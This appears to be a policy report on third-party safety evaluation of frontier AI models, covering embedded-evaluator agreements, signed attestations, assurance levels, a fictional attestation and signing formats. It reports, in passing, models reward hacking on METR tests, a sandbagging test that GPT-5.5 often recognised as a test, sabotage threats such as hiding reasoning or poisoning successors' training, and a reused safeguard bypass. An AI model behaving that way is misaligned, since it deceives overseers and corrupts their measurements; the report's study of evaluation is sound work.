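Developers published their own positions in the same month. Amodei wrote that outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence". *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI set out four areas for assessors to work on and seven principles, one of which is that the developer gets time to fix findings before publication. The idea comes from computer security, where researchers who discover a flaw usually tell the manufacturer first and publish after a fixed period, often 90 days. Without a fixed period, the developer could block publication for as long as it claimed to be working on a fix. The practice suits software flaws better than AI models, because a manufacturer can often repair a software flaw with a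 small update, but a model's tendency to deceive may have no quick repair, and customers are using the model in the meantime.

### The October 2026 talks over editorial control

Despite these pledges, as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the companies' talks with evaluators told Reuters. One person said that by 8 October the talks between Anthropic and some evaluators had progressed.

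The companies feared that embedded staff could take secrets to rivals. One proposal was to have the developer's employees watch embedded teams at work. Another was to bar an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The worry is reasonable, but both measures have drawbacks. An employee may be less frank with an evaluator if a colleague is watching. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, so a ban that applied to the whole organisation rather than to individual staff would limit it to one developer at a time and make it harder to compare companies.

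Anthropic replied that seeking significant control did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, criteria and conclusions, and decide what to publish. With new firms, it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports while they establish a working relationship. This gives the least freedom to new firms, which have the most to lose from a dispute with their first important client.

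OpenAI replied that it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said it normally redacts confidential information and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. Redaction is a narrower power than the written approval in its 2025 excerpts. Reuters had also seen a contract that can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent, so some of the older language was evidently still in use.

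### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for scope, a secure on-site environment, disputes, discussions with employees, conflicts of interest and publication. None of its headings concerns payment. Transluce has disclosed that it and its staff accept no payment for the work, though OpenAI pays for computing and supplies devices and a temporary workspace. METR's general policy is to take no compensation for risk assessments.

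ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation requires. Examples include source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different stages of training. OpenAI's Sam Altman had promised in September that evaluators would have employee-like access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements and the choice of evaluators but concludes that the agreements do not meet Altman's commitment. Transluce also writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

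The four agreements differ a good deal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months. The team will investigate whether models try to subvert the methods that keep them, or their successors, under control. It will look at whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI's own staff use the models, and whether the models' written reasoning would reveal it. A two-week test of a finished model could hardly answer these questions. Apollo plans two public reports.

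METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments within that run. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed. METR had written in October that independent experimenters would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to let METR assess its monitoring systems.

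Goodfire has a different kind of agreement. OpenAI said the primary audience for Goodfire's work is its own researchers, who will use the findings to make safety improvements, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a relying party should probably not count it as an independent check.

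Transluce has published the fullest account of its terms. From early December, its staff will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and to selected tests that OpenAI uses to look for deception and manipulation. OpenAI must approve each embedded staff member and can screen them for security problems, confidentiality problems or conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the work, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Disputes go first to a contact at OpenAI, then to its executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also go to the committee directly.

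Transluce has editorial control of its report, with two restrictions. OpenAI receives the report in advance and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also may not publish results about internal-only models, although the board committee will receive the complete findings. This second restriction preserves part of the 2025 rule on non-public models and covers the models the public currently knows least about. ITPro reports that OpenAI decided not to release its next Astra model over safety worries. Under terms like Transluce's, results about such a model would go to the board committee but not to the public.

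Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objects that a truly independent investigation would not leave OpenAI with the final say on much of what evaluators investigate. The terms do limit OpenAI's discretion somewhat. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of technical obstacles, security risks or intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold or redact it merely because it is unfavourable. This is better than an unlimited veto but hard to enforce, because if OpenAI withholds a file for security reasons, Apollo can't see the file to judge whether the reason is genuine.

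Apollo and Transluce can at least report the refusal. Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, a right it calls "meta-transparency". Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. This is a substantial improvement on OpenAI's standard excerpts from 2025, which made the terms of the agreement confidential. A reader who learns that an evaluator asked for a monitoring system's logs and did not get them knows how far to trust the evaluator's conclusions about monitoring.

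### Contact with employees

Employees can tell an evaluator which questions to ask. For example, a file may record that a monitoring system was switched on, but the engineer who runs it knows that nobody reads its alerts. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that employees "help you find your blind spots". She pointed out that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seem to have permission to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages.

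OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo may publish information from these discussions only if it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. OpenAI calls this confirmation an "attestation", but it is a statement by the developer rather than an evaluator's signed conclusion. If OpenAI declines to confirm a finding, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

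The rule protects readers from gossip and honest mistakes, but an employee with bad news may suspect that a request for confirmation will reveal them as the source. OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Some weeks before the announcement, OpenAI dismissed three employees. A spokesperson told CNBC that they had violated company policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them for how they communicated with third-party evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputed this account and said it remained committed to embedding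 external assessors.

It is unclear from the public accounts which version is right. The versions may partly describe the same events, since a company could regard some communication with an evaluator as mishandling information. Either way, the dispute gives employees a reason to want clear written rules about what they may tell an evaluator. A list of approved employees gives some protection to the people on it and probably makes everyone else more cautious.

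### Who answers for a badly configured test

Evaluations can also harm people who have no contract with anyone involved. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that Irregular had been testing models' hacking ability in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. A configuration error gave the models internet access. ITPro also linked misconfigurations at Irregular to incidents involving models from Meta and Anthropic.

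The evaluator is the more obvious party to blame for an accident because it set up the test environment, but the developer may share responsibility. The developer supplied the model, may have removed some of its safeguards for the test, and could have inspected the environment beforehand. OpenAI's published excerpts contain no clause on how the two sides would divide the cost.

Commercial contracts often deal with this through an indemnity, in which one side promises to cover certain losses of the other, and a cap on what the supplier can owe, commonly tied to its fee. If the evaluator in the earlier budget, which charged $192,000, had such a cap, the developer might bear most of the cost of a serious accident. An unpaid evaluator has no fee to tie the cap to. Without some other limit, a small non-profit could face a claim larger than its annual budget, but a cap of zero would give it little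 financial reason to be careful.

These clauses bind only the evaluator and the developer. If a test damaged an outside company's systems, that company could still try to sue either of them, and a court would probably ask who had failed to take reasonable care. Brundage and colleagues propose targeted "safe harbors", legal protections for good-faith safety research and auditing, which would apply only if the auditor followed established best practices and which must avoid a liability gap. Protecting an evaluator from a developer's lawsuit over a critical report doesn't harm outsiders, but if the protection also covered lawsuits from the victims of a careless test, those victims would have to cover their own losses.

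## What a signed safety attestation says

Developers and evaluators of frontier models have not agreed on which facts a signed attestation must contain, how to word its conclusion, or who should sign it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes what the Forum's member companies do and notes that there are no prescribed standards, and that results are difficult to compare because assessors design and analyse their tests in different ways. According to CalMatters, a group of experts in California was due to recommend in November 2026 whether to set standards for an adequate AI audit.

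In the meantime, relying parties have to use other documents, the shortest of which is the developer's summary in a system card. In its card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged the model to be well below the company's human engineers at AI research, and added that METR's external testing was "consistent with this conclusion". That sentence identifies the tester but omits which version METR tested, how long the testing lasted, and what the results were.

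An evaluator's own report contains much more than a signed attestation. METR's published report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, gives an estimate of the model's abilities with a range around it and lists the dangers METR considered. It opens with a note that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text.

An evaluator can also review a developer's risk report, in which the developer presents evidence about its own models and argues that their risk is acceptable. This is the closest existing practice to an attestation because the evaluator gives a verdict on a stated claim, although the developer chooses the claim and supplies most of the evidence. Not every risk report gets such a review. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust that helps govern Anthropic could have requested an external review of the company's August 2026 report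 but had not.

### METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) concluded that Anthropic's models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of sabotage. It used "sabotage" to mean harmful actions that a model takes on its own, against its developer's intentions, and that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), published the same day, agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low.

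Anthropic's argument covered nine routes to catastrophe, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors, and rested on three general claims about what Opus 4 could and would do. Besides giving an overall verdict, METR rated each part on whether Anthropic had provided adequate information and whether its reasoning was sound, and said whether it agreed. Readers can therefore see where the argument is weakest. For example, Anthropic claimed that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR mostly agreed, but objected that hiding a bad motive might be a fairly simple task, because training could teach a model to leave the motive out of its written reasoning. METR thought this unlikely to create a significant risk in a model as limited as Opus 4.

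Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on its planned redactions to the published report. METR considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were good, whether the company had balanced its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether any removed passage mattered to METR's disagreements with the report. It found the redactions small, clearly marked and justified on balance. The only redactions that mattered to its assessment concerned how much more computing had gone into training Opus 4 and how Opus 4.1 differed from it. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic disclosed in the final text that METR had seen an estimate of that increase in computing.

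This is useful to a relying party, who otherwise cannot tell whether a blacked-out paragraph contains a trade secret or an embarrassing result. METR also did not approve redactions automatically. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the later model Opus 4.6, assessed five redactions individually. METR would have labelled one of them differently, and thought Anthropic could have published some of the information in a redacted passage with little downside.

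The 2025 review also shows how much an evaluator may have to take on trust. METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. Anthropic first replied that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to hide what it is doing. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR therefore depended on Anthropic for both the original claim and the correction. METR also could not directly verify the computing estimates, and by the time of publication it had managed to interview only one employee to cross-check the checklist.

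### The system, the claim and the criteria

A full attestation would need more fields than METR's reviews contain. Two documents from 2026 supply many of them. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) recommends that reports describe the claim under test, the content of the tasks, the system, the budget, the methods for drawing out the model's abilities, and the checks on whether the result is valid. OpenAI is advising evaluators on how to test its own products, which calls for some caution, but most of its advice would make a model look more capable, and therefore more dangerous.

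*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes from nine countries and the European Union. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it is the network's first best-practice document, and the members completed it around the time of their July meeting in Seoul. The guidance mainly covers automatically graded tests of ability and excludes tests of safeguards, tests of AI agents and the interpretation of results. An evaluator of safeguards can therefore use its advice on record-keeping but has to find a method elsewhere. Neither document recommends including the evaluator's fee, an expiry date or a signature.

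The first field lists the exact version of the model, the company that serves it, its settings, and the safeguards in use. Without these details, a reader might apply the result to every product with the same name. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that different providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for example if one has compressed it to save computing power. Evaluators should also record whether the safeguards were on and why, so that an insurer does not mistake a test of the protected model for a test of its full abilities.

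The claim field states the question the evaluator was trying to answer. OpenAI distinguishes between claims that a model can do something at all, claims that its safeguards resist an attack, and claims that it outperforms another model. Each needs a different set-up. To compare two models, for example, an evaluator might run both in the same harness. If the harness lacks a feature that one of them needs to do its best, a reader who takes that model's score as its maximum ability will underestimate it. OpenAI acknowledges that it has not worked out how evaluators should test claims about a model's tendency to misbehave, which is the kind Anthropic makes in its sabotage reports.

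The next element is the criteria, the standard that the evaluator compares the results with. If nobody sets this standard in advance, almost any result can look like a pass. METR complained that Anthropic never specified how often, or in what way, Opus 4.6 would have to misbehave before the company abandoned its conclusion that the model had no dangerous goals. Similarly, the French government institute, as summarised by UK AISI, advises evaluators with limited resources to establish first what decision their work will inform and which results would change it.

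### Access, methods and budget

Readers could easily take "METR reviewed the report" to mean that METR verified everything in it. To prevent this, the access field should list what the evaluator examined directly, what the developer told it, and what it requested but did not receive. The field should also separate new evidence from old. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) does this by listing the material it carried over from an earlier review, including Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions.

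The methods field describes the tasks and who or what graded them. Without it, a reader could mistake a multiple-choice test about viruses for a test of laboratory skill. Evaluators often adjust their instructions to the model until it performs well. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that reporting the model's score on the same questions inflates the result. As a starting point, the network suggests using 70–80% of the questions for these adjustments and the remaining 20–30% for the final score. If another AI model does the grading, people should check a sample of its grades.

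In another piece that UK AISI summarises, the Canadian institute argues that evaluators should be as open as possible about an evaluation's purpose and methods, but should withhold things like dangerous datasets and working ways to bypass safeguards. An attestation can report that one type of attack succeeded without explaining how to carry it out.

The harness and budget need their own field because they can change the result substantially. In the UK institute's tests of hacking ability, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI concludes that evaluators should describe such a score as performance under that harness and budget, not as the model's maximum ability. It also recommends considering the expected cost of each success. An attacker who can afford to keep trying may eventually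 succeed even if the success rate is low.

The same applies to attacks on safeguards. The UK institute used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to build a harness that reused one bypass across all the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied for testing GPT-5.5. A test with simple prompts would have supported only the claim that the safeguards resist simple prompts.

An evaluator may also discover months after a test that the harness had a fault. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that every evaluation should leave a record detailed enough to show whether a customer's test used the faulty configuration. Irregular, for example, traced the accidents described earlier to the same problem in a single test scenario. A reference number for the configuration would let a relying party check whether such a fault affects the attestation it holds.

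### Results, exceptions and limits

The results field should contain a headline figure, the counts and ranges, and an explanation of how the evaluator or developer reached the figure. As evidence that Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher, Anthropic cited an internal survey in which none of 16 participants thought it could, even with three months of improvements to the surrounding tools. METR pointed out that five of the 16 had first answered that this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers after the company followed up with them. The five may have had good reasons, but METR thought the follow-up might have put pressure on them. A reader who sees only "0 of 16" would get quite a different impression of the survey from one who sees "5 of 16, then 0 after follow-up".

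An evaluator can also agree with a report's conclusion but find its evidence inadequate. In a May 2026 review of another Anthropic report, METR (2026) agreed that Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research, but found that the report's evidence didn't establish this. METR relied on other evidence, including its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research. A summary of the review needs to include both judgments, because the agreement alone would give Anthropic's report too much credit and the criticism alone could make the model seem more dangerous than METR thought it was.

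Summaries can easily leave out failures and exceptions. Anthropic used an automated scan to look for training environments that might reward a model for seeking power. It told METR privately that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the environments, and that staff had done a basic check of those instead. Without an exceptions field, a reader would assume that the scan had covered every environment. The field can also record disagreement. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the public letter from September, asks developers to let evaluators disclose where their conclusions differ from those of other evaluators and the company's staff.

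The limits field is for doubts that remain even if the evaluator ran the test correctly. Apollo Research, for instance, led GPT-5.5 to believe that a high score might cause its developer to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. The model still answered correctly, so it did not appear to be sandbagging. But in 52% of these runs, its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test of its alignment (whether it keeps to its developer's intentions), compared with none in the control runs. OpenAI notes that this is a reason for caution about the apparent lack of sandbagging. The result supports the claim that GPT-5.5 did not sandbag in a test it often recognised, which is weaker than the claim that it does not sandbag.

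### Interests, dates and signature

The interests field should state who paid the evaluator and how much, what free use of models it received, what other business it has with the developer, and what control the developer had over the text. Otherwise, readers may assume that "third-party" means independent. METR's reports already include part of this. In its March 2026 review, METR disclosed that Anthropic had a general right to veto publication, and that METR had reworded one minor point to reveal less about Anthropic's training.

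The date matters because a developer may revise its model or report while the evaluator is still working. METR wrote separate reviews of the versions of the Opus 4.6 report that it received on 11 February and 3 March. METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones because of revisions Anthropic made between those dates. An undated statement that "METR had significant concerns" could therefore refer to problems that Anthropic had already fixed. METR (2026) promised another review if later changes to the public version materially affected its opinion.

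An attestation can become wrong after it is signed, for example when the developer updates the model. Brundage and colleagues want each certification to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and to lapse when any of them changes materially. They acknowledge that the field has not agreed on how large a change counts as material. The conditions can also cover what other companies do. METR thought Anthropic's assessment of Opus 4.6 should apply only if no other major AI developer was using a Claude model at scale, because a model might have more opportunities for sabotage at a company with weaker safeguards.

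Finally, an attestation must be signed, which shows that the conclusion is the evaluator's own and not the developer's paraphrase. A digital signature can also reveal later changes to the text. Brundage and colleagues cite evidence from financial auditing that requiring the lead auditor to sign improves results, presumably because people are more careful when their name is on the document. METR's 2025 review carries only the organisation's name.

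### Why a single score misleads

METR's best-known measurement is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. The initial estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. According to OpenAI, human reviewers then found that the model had achieved some of its successes by reward hacking, or exploiting a shortcut in the test or its scoring instead of doing the task. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

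Suppose an insurer charges more to cover models with a time horizon above 10 hours. Whether GPT-5.4 falls into the more expensive group then depends entirely on whether the scoring gives credit for cheating, and a reader can't tell that from the number alone. The lower figure is the better estimate of what the model can do without cheating, but it leaves out the cheating itself, which matters because a model that cheats on tests may also cheat at work.

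eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR does not consider its test reliable at the higher figure. An attestation should give both results, the scoring rule behind each, and the number of runs scored differently under the two rules.

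### Reasonable and limited assurance

Accountants use standard terms for how much confidence a conclusion deserves. After a full audit, they give "reasonable assurance", a high level of confidence but not a guarantee. They state a positive opinion, for example that a company's annual accounts are fairly presented in all material respects. After a lighter review, which consists mainly of questions to management and analysis of the figures, they give "limited assurance" and report only that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the accounts are materially wrong.

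"We found no problem" may mean that there is no problem or that the reviewer did not look very hard, and people often confuse the two.

Brundage and colleagues adapt this idea to frontier AI with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The table below summarizes the levels as they describe them, with their January 2026 estimates of when each would become feasible.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor still takes on trust | Feasibility |
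|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; API access to several versions, limited internal information | Most of what the company says | Feasible now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; test and training logs, unredacted safety arguments, staff interviews | That the sampled areas are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models, records and decisions | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Uncertain, perhaps early 2027 |
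| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | That nobody has a completely new way to evade the checks | Uncertain, perhaps late 2027 |

The wording of the conclusion changes with the level. At AAL-1, an auditor might report that it found no evidence in three weeks of API access that a model can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, the auditor might confirm that it reproduced the company's own tests and that the company followed its release procedure. An audit would probably catch a company that was hiding something only at AAL-3 or above. Brundage and colleagues accept that AAL-1 work would not count as an audit by the standards of some other industries, but argue that it is better than self-assessment alone.

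They also give cost estimates, which they call very uncertain. AAL-1 might cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars a year. The AAL-1 range overlaps with the illustrative budget given earlier.

Real evaluations mix features of different levels. For its 2025 review, METR read Anthropic's unredacted report and internal documents, which is typical of AAL-2, but it relied heavily on statements it could not check, which is typical of AAL-1. OpenAI's embedded assessments have some other features of AAL-2, such as Apollo Research's long stay and contact with staff. It is too early to say whether any of these assessments reaches AAL-2 overall, because their reports have not yet appeared. An attestation is more informative if it names the level and lists the parts of the work that fell short of it.

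An assurance level describes how confident the auditor is in their conclusion, so a high level does not mean that a model is safe. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

### A fictional attestation

Northlight, an imaginary developer, has hired an imaginary evaluator, Calder Testing, to test the safeguards on its model Larch 3.

| Field | Entry |
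|---|---|
| System | Larch 3, version of 4 September 2026, through Northlight's public API with standard settings |
| Safeguards | Refusal training, input filter 5.1 and output filter 2.3, all on |
| Claim | The safeguards prevent ordinary API customers from getting complete answers to prohibited questions about chemical weapons |
| Criterion | Complete answers in fewer than 1% of attempts; Calder set this before testing |
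| Access | API, written description of the filters, two staff interviews; no access to the filters' code or to accounts with reduced safeguards |
| Methods | 40 prohibited questions, each tried once with 26 attack methods; two chemists graded every answer |
| Harness and budget | Automated attacker, up to 30 messages per attempt, about $3 of model use each; configuration C-17 |
| Results | 6 complete answers in 1,000 attempts: 0.6% (95% confidence interval 0.3% to 1.3%) |
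| Failures and exceptions | One method produced 5 of the 6 answers; an outage ended all 40 attempts with another method, and Calder excluded them |
| Limits | English text only; no test of other dangers, of errors in ordinary use, or of the model's own conduct |
| Interests | Fixed fee of $150,000, or 6% of Calder's annual revenue; Northlight removed one description of a filter from the full report |
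| Assurance level | Limited (AAL-1) |
| Conclusion | "We found no evidence that the tested configuration fails the stated criterion." |
| Date | Tests 7–25 September 2026; signed 2 October 2026 |
| Validity ends | When Northlight changes the model or either filter, or on 2 April 2027 at the latest |
| Signatory | Calder's lead evaluator, by name |

The conclusion is accurate, but much narrower than "this model is safe". The confidence interval extends above 1%, so Calder cannot claim that the true rate is below its criterion. At the same success rate, it would need roughly 2,500 attempts to bring the top of the interval below 1%. That calculation assumes the attempts are independent, which is doubtful because five of the six successes came from one method.

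That method is the most worrying part of the result. At the overall success rate of 0.6%, an attacker would spend an average of $3 ÷ 0.006 = $500 on model use for each complete answer. But this method worked on 5 of the 40 questions, or 12.5%, so an attacker who knew about it would spend only $3 ÷ 0.125 = $24. If Calder had required that no single method succeed more than 5% of the time, the same results would clearly have failed.

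The attestation also does not cover many risks that relying parties may care about more. A hospital's insurer would probably worry mainly about false medical advice, which Calder did not test. A bank whose account has reduced safeguards is using a configuration that Calder did not test either. If Northlight updates its output filter in November, the attestation lapses, even if the new filter is better.

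Northlight could still write in a system card that "external testing found no evidence that our safeguards fail", and a sales team could shorten this to "independently tested and safe". A fairer summary would be that the September safeguards stopped 994 of 1,000 attempts to get prohibited answers about chemical weapons, and that one method got past them in five of 40 attempts.

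## How an attestation reaches outsiders, and who may rely on it

Suppose Northlight's sales team tells an insurer that Larch 3 is "independently tested and safe". To learn what Calder concluded, the insurer needs an attestation export, a version of the attestation prepared for people outside the contract. It also needs to know whether the export is genuine, whether it still applies, and whether Calder would have to pay for a careless mistake in it.

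Most findings now reach outsiders as public text, in either the evaluator's own report, which is sometimes redacted, or the developer's system card. The full report can also be given to selected readers under a confidentiality agreement. Transluce's terms with OpenAI come close to this, because a board committee will receive results that the public won't, but that committee oversees OpenAI and is not an outside party relying on the results. Evaluators of frontier models do not seem to have a routine way for an insurer or customer to request a full report. Evaluators could also issue a signed record, a small file that the recipient's software can check automatically.

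### Restricted and public reports

Accountants have long issued one set of findings in two versions. Withum's *SOC 2 vs SOC 3 Compliance* explains that a SOC 2 report is only for the audited company's management, its customers and other specified parties. The auditor writes this restriction into the report. Sensiba's *Why You Can’t Freely Share Your SOC 2 Report* quotes typical wording: the report "should not be used by anyone other than these specified parties". The audited company usually distributes the report itself, often after the recipient signs a non-disclosure agreement.

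SOC 2 reports are restricted mainly because they describe the company's systems and security controls in detail, which would interest competitors and attackers. Readers also need to know something about the service to interpret the results.

A SOC 3 report is a version of the SOC 2 report meant for the general public. According to PBMares' *SOC 3 Reports*, the same testing supports both, but the SOC 3 report leaves out the detailed tables of tests and keeps the auditor's opinion and management's statement. Sensiba notes that Amazon and Microsoft publish their SOC 3 reports, while their SOC 2 reports are hard to obtain.

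An evaluator could copy this arrangement, but the public version would then omit the most useful part of Calder's attestation. The public would see that Calder "found no evidence that the tested configuration fails the stated criterion", but not that one method of attack produced five of the six failures. Readers of a SOC 3 report lose less, because auditors test against a common set of criteria and readers can tell roughly what the company achieved from the opinion alone. AI evaluators still write their own criteria, so even a short public version of a safety attestation should include the claim, the criterion, the failures and the limits.

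### A signed record, step by step

The first step in making a signed record for Larch 3 is to identify the model. Northlight runs the model's files through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a 64-character string called a digest. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same digest. Because Calder's conclusion also depends on Northlight's filters, the record needs digests for those too.

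Calder then attaches its claim to the digests. In the format of in-toto, an open-source project for securing software, it does this with a short statement containing the digests, the type of claim and the claim itself. The in-toto *Statement layer specification* makes file names optional and matches files only by digest, so a renamed copy of Larch 3 still matches the record, but an updated version does not.

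Next, Calder signs the statement with a private key, a secret number that only Calder holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key made the signature and that nobody has altered the text since. *Software attestations*, from the SLSA software security framework, recommends that the signature also cover the type of message. Otherwise an attacker might pass off a statement signed for one purpose as something else.

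The recipient must also check who owns the key, because a fraudster can create one under Calder's name and produce a mathematically valid signature. IBM's *Signature verification* explains how to check the company's Granite models, and the user has to specify the IBM identity that should have signed them. An insurer could do the same for Calder if it already knew and trusted the firm. For a less familiar evaluator, it would need a list of recognised evaluators. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme, with several tiers and specialty endorsements, that could supply such a list.

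Finally, the recipient checks whether Calder has withdrawn the record. If Northlight changes a filter, the attestation lapses before its expiry date, but the old signature still passes every mathematical check. The recipient's software therefore has to consult a list that Calder keeps up to date. An insurer that only has a PDF on file gets no warning. Calder can update the list only if Northlight reports the change, so their contract should require Northlight to report it.

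### Three formats compared

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has a format for signing models in which a signature file lists every file in the model with its digest, and one signature covers the whole list. OpenSSF says support for an optional section of custom notes is still to come. The format's software, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1*, puts an in-toto statement inside the signature file, so the format is compatible with in-toto. A developer could sign its model with the OpenSSF format, and an evaluator could use in-toto to attach findings to the same files.

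Verifiable Credentials are a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard for things like digital diplomas and licences. An issuer signs the credential, a holder keeps it, and a verifier checks it. Here, Calder would be the issuer, Northlight the holder and the insurer the verifier.

| | in-toto statement | OpenSSF model signature | W3C Verifiable Credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Claims about software | Showing that a model's files are unaltered | Claims about people, organisations or things |
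| How it identifies the subject | Digests | A digest of every file | Usually an identifier; a digest is optional |
| Possible claims | Any, in a format both sides understand | That the signer signed these files | Any, in a vocabulary both sides understand |
| Expiry and withdrawal | No standard field; the claim itself can include them | Only through the signer's certificate, if there is one | Optional dates and a link to a status list |

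The W3C's status list is a long string of ones and zeros in which each credential has its own position. To withdraw a credential, the issuer changes its digit from 0 to 1. A verifier downloads the whole list, so the issuer can't tell which credential the verifier is checking. An insurer could therefore check Larch 3's status without revealing to Calder that it was considering a policy.

For safety findings, the in-toto format identifies what the evaluator tested more precisely, while the W3C format handles withdrawal better. An evaluator could combine them by putting in-toto digests into a W3C credential. None of the evaluators described so far seems to issue its findings in any of the three formats. The in-toto project has a standard format for software test results, but it reduces the outcome to a pass, a warning or a failure. Evaluators would have to agree on a more detailed format, which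 is probably harder than adopting the signing software.

### What a signature leaves open

A valid signature shows where a statement came from and that it has not been altered, but not that Calder's chemists graded the answers correctly, or even that Calder ran the test. The W3C standard also warns that verifying a credential does not establish that its claims are true.

The digest is also weaker evidence when the evaluator doesn't have the model's files. Calder tested Larch 3 through Northlight's public API, so it could not calculate the digest itself. It would have to copy the digest from Northlight and sign a record about files it had never seen. To avoid misleading readers, Calder would need to disclose this in the record's access field.

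Customers of an online service have the same difficulty because they receive only the answers. Someone who downloads an open-weight model, by contrast, can calculate its digest and compare it with the record. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a provider could save money without the customer noticing, such as substituting a smaller model, compressing the advertised one, shortening its reasoning or returning an old answer to a similar question. An honest provider creates the same problem when it updates a filter, because customers can't detect the change from the answers.

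More testing cannot fully solve this. Adversarial tests can expose bad behaviour, but *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) points out that they cannot verify that the served model is the expected version. Model signing doesn't help either, because it covers stored files, not the answers a service sends out.

A Microsoft Azure service partly solves the problem. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes how the service runs a language model in protected hardware and publishes a policy naming the approved versions of the model, its software and its instructions. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documented such a service, and that Google did not offer this protection for its Gemini models through its main business API.

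### Running the test inside secure hardware

The protected hardware is called a secure enclave, or trusted execution environment. It keeps data in memory encrypted, so even the computer's operator cannot read it. When the enclave starts, the chip calculates digests of the software and signs them with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. Engineers also call this signed report an attestation, but it only identifies the software and contains no judgment about safety.

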